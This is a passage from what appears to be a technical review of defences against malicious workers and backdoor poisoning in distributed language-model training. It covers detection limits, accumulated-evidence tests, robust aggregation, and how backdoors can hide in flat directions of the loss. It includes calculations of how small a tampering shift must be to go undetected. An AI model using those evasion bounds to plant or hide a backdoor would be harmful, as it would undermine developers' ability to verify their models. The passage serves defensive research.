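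The running average made a large difference in one test, where some workers sent outdated intermediate results. With it, the detector flagged every malicious worker and no honest one, and the final validation loss, measured on text held out from training, was 3.83. When Dolatabadi and colleagues removed the running average and compared each worker only with the mean of the current step, 77% of the workers the detector flagged were honest, and the loss was 6.25.

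The researchers measure detection accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged workers that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious workers that were flagged). They describe the scores as consistently above 90%, which is true of most individual attacks on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Scores were 87% to 90% when several kinds of attack were mixed together, and 79.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 176 workers. In that larger run, the detector missed 31% of the malicious workers, and the validation loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 in a clean run.

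Across the more than 75 attack set-ups, the weak attacks that tended to escape detection also raised the loss less. On one dataset, detection had an F1 score of zero for four simple manipulations of gradients. These raised the validation loss by 0.07 to 0.17 from the clean run's 3.82. A rise of 0.17 typically lowers the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 16%. That is mild compared with the attacks that pushed the loss above 10, but it would be a serious setback for a developer of a large model.

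Dolatabadi and colleagues also derive a limit on undetected changes. Let τ be the detection threshold, γ the malicious share of workers at a stage, and L the most that the distance measure can change per unit of change in the signal. A malicious worker escapes detection if the size ε of its change satisfies

ε ≤ τ / (L · (1 + γ))

With τ = 0.1, L = 1 and a quarter of the workers malicious, any change up to 0.08 passes. The researchers treat this as the largest change that can pass, but the derivation shows only that every change below the limit passes. L is the measure's greatest possible response, and a particular change may produce a much smaller one. For example, a change at right angles to the gradient barely affects its norm. The formula therefore gives the minimum room that a threshold leaves an attacker, and a defender would have to test how much more there is.

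### Low harm to the loss and backdoors

Dolatabadi and colleagues use their limit to show that training still converges to a region where the gradient of the training loss is small, and that this region grows with the threshold. The theorem supports their conclusion about sabotage but not a similar conclusion about backdoors, because a trigger that is absent from the training data does not contribute to the training loss.

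Their experiments leave the same gap. All the attacks they tested aimed to disrupt training, and the researchers place backdoors outside the scope of their work. One attacker knew how the detector worked and copied its running average. The detector caught this attacker every time, but the aim of disrupting training could have made the attack easier to catch than a backdoor.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, found that the validation loss of a 1-billion-parameter language model barely changed when a participant planted a backdoor during fine-tuning. The MNIST classifier likewise lost less than one percentage point of accuracy while its backdoor worked almost perfectly. So a small effect on validation loss is not evidence that an undetected change left no backdoor.

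A single step moves the parameters very little, so a change small enough to fall within the spread of honest updates might be too small to plant a lasting backdoor unless many such changes add up. To find out, researchers would have to run a detector such as Sentinel against attempts to plant backdoors and measure the attack success rate as well as the loss. A defender can also test behavior directly, as Biswas and colleagues did with adapters. Their filter used each recipient's own adapter as the trusted reference and came within 0.6 percentage points of a filter that was given the identities of the malicious participants.

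### Too few sites for a majority

Robust rules work best with many independent workers, but a company may train at only two or three sites. Suppose three sites report 0, 0 and 1 for one parameter, and one of them is dishonest. If the two zeros are the honest values, the correct average is 0, and a rule whose error is limited by the honest spread has to return 0 because the honest sites agree exactly. But the honest values could equally be 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The rule is then off by 0.5, as far as each honest site is from the average.

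Allouah and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever rule the defender chooses, the worst-case squared error is at least f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest updates. The table shows the square root of this factor, which expresses the error as a share of the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average.

| Workers or sites | Dishonest | Worst-case error, at least |
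|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no limit possible |
| 3 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 1 | 35% |
| 51 | 12 | 67% |
| 100 | 1 | 10% |

With two sites, the median is the same as the average, the trimmed mean can't safely drop either site's gradient, and Krum does not apply. A site may contain thousands of machines, but they don't provide independent evidence if an intruder controls the whole site or alters their summed gradient on the link.

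Small groups are also a weakness in larger systems. In the main experiments with Sentinel, each stage had eight workers, exactly two of which were malicious. If each worker instead had an independent 25% chance of being malicious, a stage would lack an honest majority about 11% of the time. In a system with 16 such stages, at least one would lack it about 85% of the time. This matters because Sentinel treats abnormal behavior by more than half of a stage's workers as a shift in the data and clears the flags.

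Two sites can still check whether their gradients differ more than usual. Let s be the typical length of the noise in each site's gradient. The noise at the two sites is independent, so honest gradients differ by about 1.41s. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 5% across steps, and the alarm is set three standard deviations, or 15%, above the mean. A change to one site's gradient, at right angles to the honest difference, would have to be longer than about 0.8s to set off the alarm. Averaging the two gradients would halve a change of that size to 0.4s, while the ordinary noise in the average is about 0.7s. The alarm would not show which site was at fault.

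The most direct remedy is to have both sites compute a gradient from the same batch. Honest results should then agree except for rounding, so even a small change stands out. The reviewer who criticized the small experiments of Baruch and colleagues also pointed out that DRACO, a defense based on redundant gradients, does not assume that harmful changes are large. Redundancy slows training, however. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that duplicating all the work in their system would halve its speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second. A mismatch between two copies also doesn't show which site was tampered with, so the defender needs a third computation on hardware that the intruder could not have reached.

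## Do small changes spread over many steps stay hidden?

A change that passes for ordinary variation at one step barely moves the model, so an attacker would have to repeat it. Repetition increases the effect but also makes the change easier to detect, because the additions accumulate faster than the gradient noise. Suppose an attacker adds the same vector, of length b, to one site's gradient at every step. After T steps, the additions sum to a vector of length Tb. Noise from different batches partly cancels, so if its standard deviation along that vector's direction is σ per step, its sum along that direction is typically about √T·σ.

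With b = 0.1σ, the shift at any single step is a tenth of the typical noise. After 100 steps, the accumulated shift and the accumulated noise are both about 10σ. After 10,000 steps, the shift is 1,000σ and the noise is only 100σ. A defender who keeps each site's history can make all three comparisons, while one who uses the single-step tests from the last section can make only the first.

### Adding up the evidence

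The defender first has to remove the true gradient, which changes as the model learns but is common to all sites. Subtracting the average of many other sites' updates from one site's update leaves that site's noise plus any added shift.

If the defender already suspects a particular direction, the test is to add up how far the site's updates lean that way. The evidence after T steps, in standard deviations, is

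b√T / σ

For b = 0.1σ, 2,500 steps give 5 standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce.

The defender usually won't know when the tampering began, and a total that includes earlier honest steps dilutes the evidence. The classic CUSUM test avoids this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* (Chen, Wang and Samworth, 2020) builds on a version in which each step adds b(x − b/2) to the total, where x is the new measurement and b is the shift, both in units of σ. For b = 0.1, honest steps lower the total by 0.005 on average and shifted steps raise it by 0.005. An alarm set at 13 would go off falsely less than once in 440,000 steps on average, about the length of the K2-Horizon run's first phase, and would catch the shift after roughly 2,600 steps. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020)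 proves that the delay is on the order of σ²/b² times a logarithmic factor, so halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay.

Without a suspected direction, the defender can measure the squared length of the summed vector. Let d be the number of parameters, each with noise σ. After T steps the noise contributes Tσ²d to the squared length on average, with a standard deviation of Tσ²√(2d), and the shift contributes T²b². The evidence is therefore about

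Tb² / (σ²√(2d))

For a billion parameters and b = 10σ, one step gives 0.002 standard deviations, and about 2,240 steps give 5. The noise vector in a single step is about 31,600σ long, so a shift of 10σ is 0.03% of its length. But a defender who knew the direction of the shift would measure it at 10 standard deviations on the first step.

| Length of the shift | Steps to reach 5 standard deviations, direction known | Direction unknown, a billion parameters |
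|---|---|---|
| σ | 25 | about 224,000 |
| 10σ | 1 | about 2,240 |
| 100σ | 1 | about 23 |

Chen and colleagues prove delays of a similar form for their own method. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the delay is about √d·σ²/b² when the shift is spread over many parameters, and s·σ²/b² when it is concentrated in s parameters, with s less than √d. For a shift of 10σ in a billion-parameter model, these formulas give 316 steps if the shift is spread out and 10 if it is confined to 1,000 parameters. However, their algorithm stores about d² numbers, which would be 10¹⁸ here. The squared-length test needs one running sum per site, which takes 4 gigabytes for a billion parameters at four bytes each. A defender could save memory by tracking a million random combinations of the parameters instead, but would then need about 32 times as many steps.

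With only two sites, the defender has to test the difference between them, which has twice the noise variance of one site, so the 2,240 steps become about 4,470. The defender also has fewer updates to add up when the sites exchange them rarely. Over the 200 exchanges of the DiLoCo experiment, a shift in an unknown direction would have to be about 33σ long to reach 5 standard deviations, where σ is now the noise in one exchanged update.

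The same formulas give the largest constant shift that could stay hidden for a whole run. Over 450,000 steps, the shift would have to stay below about 0.0075σ per step to escape a test in the right direction, and below about 0.7σ per step to escape the test for an unknown direction. In the second case the shifts could add up to about 317,000σ, which is only 1.5% of the length of the accumulated noise but 473 times the typical honest drift along that direction. Keeping a history considerably reduces how much an attacker can hide, but in a large model a harmful shift could still go undetected unless the defender also has some idea of which direction to test.

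### Correlated and uneven noise

All of this assumes three things that don't hold in real training: the noise is independent from step to step, the noise is equally large in every parameter, and honest sites have the same average gradient.

The squared-length test is especially sensitive to errors in the estimated noise variance. Reaching 5 standard deviations in the billion-parameter example requires detecting a 0.022% excess in the squared length, so an error of 0.022% in the variance estimate would cause a false alarm. The defender can remove most of this problem by summing odd-numbered and even-numbered steps separately and taking the dot product of the two sums. Independent noise makes the dot product zero on average, whatever the size of the noise, while a constant shift makes it positive. This method needs about 1.4 times as many steps, or 3,160 in the example.

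*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to identify dishonest machines. Each machine computes two gradients on random halves of a reserved batch, and its neighbors use the pair to score it. The method controls the expected share of honest machines among those it flags, without assuming a particular noise distribution. Zhang and colleagues point out that standard tests such as Hotelling's T² become unreliable as the number of parameters grows relative to the number of samples. However, their procedure checks only once, after a warm-up phase, so it would miss a machine that began tampering later.

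Their guarantees also assume that honest machines draw data from the same distribution. If an honest site trains on more computer code than another, its gradient has a persistent shift that grows as Tb, just as a tampered one would, so waiting longer doesn't separate the two. A trusted scheduler can help by assigning batches to sites at random or rotating the data between sites, so that a shift caused by the data follows the data from site to site.

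Noise is also very unequal across parameters. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), it depends on the current state of the model and is much stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose the total noise is unchanged but confined to 1% of the parameters. The squared length then fluctuates ten times as much, so a defender who assumed equal noise would mistake an ordinary fluctuation for one of 10 standard deviations. Correcting the test's threshold would raise the wait from 2,240 to about 22,400 steps. Dividing each parameter's value by its own typical noise is better, because a shift in the parameters with little noise then stands out.

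*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) finds that in small language-model training runs, the noise grows in proportion to the gradient and produces extreme values more often than a bell curve would. The defender therefore has to update the noise estimate during the run and cap how much any one step adds to the sum, or a few unusual batches could dominate it.

One violation of the independence assumption helps the defender. Training software usually uses every example in a dataset once before repeating any. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that, with the parameters held fixed, the noise over one full pass must then sum to zero. Halfway through the pass, its typical sum is about 71% of what independent noise would give. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports a clear reduction in variance in a small network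 whose parameters did change. A threshold based on independent noise would therefore be somewhat too cautious, which delays detection but doesn't cause false alarms.

### Why rules without memory fail

Most robust aggregation rules use none of this history. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that this is a fundamental weakness. Their theorem covers any method whose output would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names at every step, including the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

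A rule that combines gradients without remembering earlier steps can't always tell tampering from honest variation. Suppose that in one run, the same 10 of 100 workers add 1 to a gradient entry at every step. In another run, all 100 workers are honest, but each draws an unusual batch about one step in ten, and that batch adds 1 to the same entry. With the workers' names shuffled, the two runs look alike. But the correct average is 0.1 higher in the second run, because the extra amount is honest and should be included, so no rule without memory can be right in both. A record of what each worker sent would distinguish the runs within a few dozen steps.

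The theorem states that for some training problems the loss after t steps must satisfy

E[f(x_t)] − f(x*) ≥ c · δσ² / μ

The left side is the expected gap between the loss at the current parameters, x_t, and the lowest possible loss, which occurs at x*. On the right, δ is the share of workers that are dishonest, σ² is the variance of an honest worker's whole gradient, μ is the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction, and c is a fixed constant. Since the bound doesn't shrink as t grows, more training can't remove the error.

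A short calculation explains the form of the bound. Dishonest workers who stay within the noise can bias the average gradient by about σ√δ. The parameters drift until the slope of the loss cancels this bias, at a distance of σ√δ/μ from the minimum. The loss there is higher by μ/2 times the squared distance, or δσ²/(2μ). The parameters therefore need not drift without limit, even though the biases keep adding up, because the opposing slope of a curved loss grows with distance from the minimum. If the curvature is a hundred times lower, the parameters settle a hundred times farther away.

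The theorem describes only the worst case among bowl-shaped problems, and a language model's loss isn't bowl-shaped. It also requires at least 4(1 + log t) dishonest workers, where t is the number of steps. That means at least four for a single step and 57 for a run of 450,000 steps, so the theorem doesn't cover training at two or three sites. The worst-case limits of Allouah and colleagues are more relevant to such small groups.

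Karimireddy and colleagues also show that rules of this kind can lower accuracy even when every worker is honest. They trained a digit classifier on 16 honest workers with data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. The median-based rules reached only about 75% accuracy because the model learned the two most common digits and ignored the rest. Language data contains many kinds of rare text, which a model trained under these rules could similarly fail to learn.

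### Averaging each worker's gradients

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is worker momentum. Instead of its latest gradient g, each worker sends a running average m of its own gradients:

m_new = (1 − β) · g + β · m_old

The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps. Averaging shrinks independent noise but not a constant shift, so a robust rule applied to the averages has a better chance of distinguishing the shift from the noise. Here is the arithmetic for a shift of 0.3σ.

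| β | Steps covered, roughly | Remaining noise | Shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23σ | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07σ | 4.2 |

The averaging has to happen before the software combines the workers' updates. AdamW also keeps a running average, but usually of the combined gradient, which mixes one worker's shift with the other workers' updates.

Karimireddy and colleagues pair momentum with a new rule, centered clipping. The server starts from the previous step's result, measures how far each worker's average is from it, shortens any difference that exceeds a set length, and then averages the differences. With momentum and a suitable robust rule, they prove that the average squared gradient falls toward zero at a rate of about

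√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

where n is the number of workers. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound, even with dishonest workers present. The proof for centered clipping covers a dishonest share of up to 10%. In experiments with 25 workers training an image classifier, 5 or 11 of them dishonest, momentum generally improved every rule they tried.

This theorem concerns the training loss, so it doesn't cover backdoor attacks, which Karimireddy and colleagues describe as "orthogonal to the training attacks discussed here". The running average could still expose the constant shift that plants a backdoor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any shift it misses is harmless.

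A detector that keeps a history can still miss small, constant shifts. Dolatabadi and colleagues' Sentinel averages only the reference over time, so each worker's own noise stays in the comparison. Its only record of an individual worker is a violation count, which a constant shift doesn't affect if it is too small to cause a violation. The malicious workers' signals also enter the average, so if a quarter of the workers have the same shift, the reference moves a quarter of the way toward them. Keeping an average for each worker as well would address both problems but require more memory.

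### SafeguardSGD's two windows

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes SafeguardSGD, a defense that tests accumulated gradients. It keeps two sums of gradients for each worker, one over a short window of steps and one over a longer window. At every step, and for each window, it looks for a reference worker whose sum is within a set distance of the sums of more than half the workers. It removes any worker whose sum is more than twice that distance from the reference worker's sum in either window, then averages the remaining workers' gradients.

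The permitted distance grows with the square root of the window length, as the noise does. Over 400 steps, honest differences grow about 20-fold, while a constant shift grows 400-fold. Allen-Zhu and colleagues observed this pattern in a test where a worker began tampering partway through. Its distance from the reference grew like the other workers' at first, then linearly once the tampering began.

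In the convergence proof, the short window ensures that the loss keeps falling, and the long window ensures that training can leave saddle points, where the gradient is close to zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. In practice, a single window often worked nearly as well.

In the main experiment, on CIFAR-10, 4 of 10 workers were dishonest. Training on the honest workers alone gave 91.7% accuracy. Under the attack introduced by Baruch and colleagues, which makes small, repeated shifts, accuracy was 91.8% with SafeguardSGD and between 21% and 33% with the older rules, none of which used information from earlier steps.

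Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack to stay within SafeguardSGD's thresholds. The software caught none of the dishonest workers, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points to 89.3%. That roughly fits their argument that changes within the thresholds have a negligible effect on convergence. But on the harder CIFAR-100, accuracy was 60% under this attack, compared with 68% under the repeated shifts that the software caught. None of these experiments tested a backdoor.

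The method also depends on good thresholds, and setting them in the experiments required a trial run on an honest worker. The developer of a large model can't repeat the whole run to set thresholds, but could estimate them from a closely guarded early part of training and update them as the noise changes.

The length of the window matters because the sums reset when it ends. Suppose an alarm goes off when the sum in a known direction reaches 5 of its own standard deviations. With a full history of 450,000 steps, the hidden shifts can add up to at most about 3,400σ. If the sum resets every 1,000 steps, up to 158σ can pass in each of 450 windows, for a total of about 71,000σ. Making the window four times as long halves the total. A defender should therefore keep a long sum alongside any short one, even if only the short one can remove a site automatically.

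### Dishonest parties that change

A worker's history is useful only if the same worker stays dishonest. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different workers can be dishonest at each step, their lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. For example, if a constant shift rotated evenly among three sites, their sums would all drift together, and no comparison between sites would reveal it. Registering participants in advance prevents outsiders from adopting new identities, as Karimireddy and colleagues suggest, but doesn't help if one intruder controls several sites.

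*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) shows that worker momentum can fail even when the set of dishonest workers changes in only about √T of T steps. For 450,000 steps, that is around 670 changes, or 0.15% of steps, ignoring constant factors. In one experiment, 8 of 17 workers were dishonest, and the software drew a new set of 8 at regular intervals. With β = 0.99, which averages over about 100 steps, training failed when the set changed every 100 steps. With β = 0.9, training still worked well when the set changed every 20 steps. Averaging over more steps catches smaller constant shifts but is more vulnerable to switching, because after a worker becomes honest again, its average still contains what it sent while dishonest.

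SafeguardSGD can cope if the set of malicious workers changes between its windows, since it can readmit every worker when a window restarts. Dorfman and colleagues object that an attacker need not keep to that schedule. Their method, DynaBRO, mostly replaces averaging over past steps with averaging within a step. The server picks a number J at random, equal to 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. Each worker then computes 2^J gradients at the same parameters. The server combines the workers' averages with a robust rule twice, once using all of these gradients and once using half of them. It multiplies the difference by 2^J and adds it to a result based on one gradient per worker. On average, the corrected result matches what the robust rule would produce from a very large batch, which has little noise to hide an attacker's changes.

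For a run of 450,000 steps, each worker would have to compute an average of about 18 gradients per step. Dorfman and colleagues therefore compared methods at equal total computation. In ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, momentum did slightly better when few workers were dishonest at a time, and their method did much better when many were. A developer of a large language model is unlikely to accept so many extra gradients at every step, although a few large-batch comparisons during a run would be feasible.

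The set of active workers can also change because some are absent. Suppose ten workers take part in each step and each has an independent 20% chance of being dishonest. Dishonest workers are then a majority in only 0.6% of steps, but the chance of at least one such step is 47% over 100 steps and 99.8% over 1,000. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes this point about networks whose members connect only some of the time, and proposes holding updates back until enough have arrived.

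In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026), the server combines the running averages of present workers with the last known averages of absent workers, which it gradually scales down. Averages from dishonest workers then remain a minority of those combined, even when most of the workers present are dishonest. The method achieved the best accuracy in an image-classification test with 20% of workers dishonest and only 10% taking part at a time. It still assumes that the same workers are dishonest throughout training.

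Repeating some of the work on trusted hardware avoids this limit, which applies to any check that only compares sites with one another. The repeated work gives a correct result to compare with a site's update, so the check doesn't depend on what the other sites sent or on which sites were dishonest before.

### A backdoor in decentralized post-training

The experiments so far mostly measured sabotage. The fine-tuning study by Ersoy and colleagues is more relevant to backdoors, because the change built up during training and the researchers measured both the planted behavior and the loss. Their model responded safely to 80% of unsafe requests without the trigger, but only 6% with the trigger in the prompt. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the prompts.

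The validation loss was measured on ordinary fine-tuning data and barely changed, so an operator watching only that curve would have had little reason to stop the run. The main results don't include the gradient norm, so we can't tell from them whether it also looked normal.

This study shows that a lasting backdoor can accumulate in a language model while the clean loss hardly moves. The dishonest participant held one of the model's four groups of layers and could change those weights directly. The study doesn't show that someone with less control, who could only alter gradients on a link between sites, could do the same. It didn't test a defense, but a trusted copy of the same layers, given the same inputs and starting weights, would have ended up with different weights from the dishonest participant's.

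## Why can the weights change while the training loss hardly moves?

A model can acquire a backdoor while its validation loss barely changes, as in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, because the loss is far more sensitive to some changes in the weights than to others. The slope and curvature of the loss describe that sensitivity.

### Slope and curvature

Let d now stand for a change in the weights, with one entry per parameter. If the change is small, the loss changes by about

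ΔL ≈ g · d + ½ dᵀHd

In the first term, g is the gradient of the loss at the current weights, so g · d is how much the loss would change if the slope stayed constant. The second term accounts for the slope changing along the way. H is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column per parameter. Each entry gives how fast the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. Multiplying H by d on both sides gives a single number, dᵀHd, which equals cs² for a move of length s in a direction with curvature c.

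Suppose the slope is zero and the weights move a distance of 0.1. If the curvature in that direction is 100, the loss rises by ½ · 100 · 0.1² = 0.5, which would stand out on a plot of the loss. If the curvature is 0.001, the loss rises by only 0.000005. The usual fluctuation of the loss in the K2-Horizon run was 0.012, which is 2,400 times as large. Raising the loss by 0.012 would take a move of only 0.015 in the high-curvature direction, compared with 4.9 in the low-curvature direction, if the approximation still held over that distance.

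The slope is rarely exactly zero during training, and in a flat direction it can change the loss more than the curvature does. With a slope of 0.001, the same move of 0.1 changes the loss by 0.0001, 20 times as much as a curvature of 0.001 does. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) tested this in four small networks trained on a memory task by moving the weights 300 steps along the flat direction in which the loss rose fastest. The loss grew about tenfold, and at each step the slope contributed 100 to 1,000 times as much as the curvature. A long series of moves in a flat direction can therefore still change the loss noticeably.

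Curvature also affects how quickly ordinary training undoes a change. Under simple gradient descent with learning rate η, each step shrinks a displacement in a direction with curvature c by a fraction ηc. If η is 0.001, a displacement halves in about 7 steps when the curvature is 100. When the curvature is 0.001, halving takes about 693,000 steps, which is longer than the first phase of the K2-Horizon run. Real training adds noise and uses more complex optimizers, so these figures only illustrate how much longer a change can last in a flat direction.

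### How common are flat directions?

Every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, whose contributions to the second term simply add up. The curvature along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue, and the list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store.

The memory networks that Huang and colleagues studied had only 4,611 parameters, so the researchers could compute every eigenvalue. They summarized the spectrum with the participation ratio,

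(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where λ runs over the eigenvalues. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. The average over five trained networks was 23.2, so about 23 of the 4,611 dimensions carried nearly all the curvature.

However, the eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no clear boundary between steep and flat directions. If "flat" means a curvature below a thousandth of the largest, 95.8% of directions were flat, but with a cutoff of one ten-millionth, only 36.9% were. In separate tests on image classifiers, the flat share grew as the networks became wider and shrank as the number of classes rose. A large language model is much bigger than these networks and has a harder task, so its flat share is hard to predict from these results.

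Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They avoided storing the Hessian by moving the weights slightly forward and backward along a direction v and computing the gradient at both points:

Hv ≈ (gradient at θ + εv − gradient at θ − εv) / 2ε

Here θ stands for the weights and ε for a small distance. Each such product requires two gradient computations, and an algorithm estimates eigenvalues from a series of these products.

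For the 120-billion-parameter model, the series had ten steps and used passages of 64 tokens, so each random starting direction gave at most ten estimated eigenvalues. Some were large and negative, so the loss curved downward in those directions and the model was not at a minimum for that text. Granziol and Juarev call the plot "only indicative" because they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on. The plot is evidence that researchers can probe curvature at this scale, but ten values are too few to establish what share of the 120 billion directions is flat.

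### Symmetries and rare inputs

*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) attributes most flat directions to symmetries, which are ways of changing the weights without changing what the network computes. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3 outputs 6x. Changing the weights to 4 and 1.5 still gives 6x for every input, so the loss doesn't change.

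Linear networks have many such symmetries. Practical networks put a nonlinear function between layers, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU preserves the rescaling in the example exactly but slightly breaks most of the other symmetries, so the loss has a small curvature along the corresponding directions.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained an image classifier with 410,880 parameters and compared it with a linear version of the same network. The theory predicts only 900 directions of substantial curvature in the linear version. Moving the weights along 383,232 of the remaining 409,980 directions doesn't change the linear network's output for any input. Moving them along the other 26,748 changes the output only in response to patterns that hardly vary across the training images.

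The real network largely matched the prediction. All but nine of its 900 steepest directions had almost no overlap with the linear network's flat ones. However, the researchers had rescaled the images so that 100 patterns carried most of the variation. The division was less sharp with unscaled images. They expect the explanation to extend to the fully connected layers in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but didn't test it there.

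The two kinds of flatness have different consequences for security. A move along an exact symmetry can't hide a backdoor, because the model responds to every input as before, including inputs with the trigger. It only complicates the weight-based monitors described later, since the weights can change a lot without affecting behavior.

Some flat directions do matter, but only for rare inputs. Moving the weights along them changes the model's outputs on those inputs, which the training data seldom contains. Such a change could encode a backdoor with a rare trigger. These directions made up only 6.5% of the flat ones in the linear comparison, but even a small percentage of a large model's directions would be many.

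### One set of weights, two loss functions

The average training loss, as before, combines the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the fraction p of tokens that follow the trigger. Let the triggered loss now measure how well the model predicts the developer's intended behavior, so that a working backdoor raises it. The Hessians combine in the same proportions as the losses:

H = (1 − p) · H(ordinary) + p · H(triggered)

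Suppose the weights move by 0.1 in a direction where both losses have zero slope, but the curvature is 0.001 for the ordinary loss and 600 for the triggered loss. The ordinary loss rises by 0.000005, while the triggered loss rises by 3, which typically cuts the probability of the intended token about twentyfold. If one token in a million follows the trigger, the average training loss rises by only 0.000008. The trigger would have to affect about one token in 250 for the rise to match the usual fluctuation in the K2-Horizon run.

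If the trigger never occurs in the training batches, even a perfect measurement of curvature on those batches would contain no information about H(triggered).

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a real language model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The model could recite some training passages word for word. For each of these passages, the loss rises steeply in certain directions, because a small change to the weights in those directions breaks the recitation. But the directions differ between passages, so the loss looks flat in each of them when averaged over all the training data. If a direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one document in a million and zero for the rest, its average curvature is 0.001.

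When the researchers removed low-curvature components from the weights of three layers, exact recitation of a set of training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model's scores were 95% to 106% of their original values on logical reasoning tests but only 66% to 74% on mathematics. Reciting a passage resembles a backdoor because both are specific responses to rare inputs, and the experiment shows that such responses can depend on weight directions along which the loss is flat on average.

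Removing those components still raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so the loss rose by about 0.18, or 15 times the usual fluctuation in the K2-Horizon run. The researchers removed many components at once, and a narrower change might affect the loss less.

They also approximated the curvature by treating each weight matrix separately. Granziol and Juarev tested a related simplification, which ignores interactions between layers, on a 0.6-billion-parameter model and found an average error 94% of the size of the correct result. The ranking of directions by curvature is therefore uncertain, but the fall in recitation was measured directly from the model's behavior.

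Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that a single change can affect two losses differently. They computed an update to the same OLMo-2 model from a mixture of mathematical and general web text, then measured how far the weights could move along that update before the loss on other data rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on general web text was about ten times as sharp along the update as the losses on the other tests.

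A defender could apply this measurement to a received update, using several secret text datasets. Like the before-and-after loss check described earlier, it needs only forward passes and would miss a backdoor if the text doesn't contain its trigger.

A model's average loss on a set of data can also stay the same while its answers on that data change. Huang and colleagues changed the weights of a 22-million-parameter image classifier while holding its average loss on 512 images roughly constant. The classifier's top answer changed on 17% to 21% of those images, but the average loss stayed about the same because improvements on some images offset errors on others. When they instead held all 1,000 class scores for each image roughly constant, fewer than 1% of the top answers changed.

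Comparing a model's full outputs with those of a trusted copy is therefore a much stricter check than comparing average losses. The trusted copy must be at the same training step, because honest training also changes the outputs. Even if the outputs match on the tested inputs, they may differ on others, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning in flat directions

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, found that training relies on flat directions in small networks. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer on sentence classification until at least 95% of the gradient's length typically lay in the two steepest directions. When they then restricted updates to those two directions, the training loss stopped falling. When they instead removed those directions from every update, the loss fell about as well as in normal training.

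One explanation is that the loss resembles a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Gradient noise pushes the weights slightly up the sides, which produces large gradients pointing back toward the floor, while lasting progress comes from moving along the floor. When researchers removed the noise by using all the data at every step, the gradient quickly turned away from the steepest directions.

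One example is a loss of ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely in the steep x direction. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. Most of the possible improvement is therefore in the y direction, which has little effect on the gradient norm. Doubling the y part of the gradient would raise the norm by less than 0.4%.

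*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* accepts that updates in the steep directions don't meaningfully reduce the loss. It argues that these directions still matter because noise in them lowers the sharpness of the loss (its largest curvature).

These results weaken the case that tampering in flat directions would stay hidden, because the tampering could interfere with learning and eventually slow the fall in the training loss. But honest training also moves the weights in flat directions, so a defender can't treat such movement alone as suspicious. The results also don't rule out a change that affects only rare inputs and leaves the rest of learning intact.

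### Are backdoored models sharper?

Backdoored models can be sharper than clean ones, which is unexpected if backdoors sit in flat directions. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) reports this for image classifiers, even with curvature measured on clean data. For four types of backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, the largest eigenvalue was between 564 and 716. Fine-tuning the whole network on a small set of clean images reduced it to between 2 and 5. The attack success rate fell from 100% to about 5%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 7 percentage points. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also reports that backdoored models are sharper.

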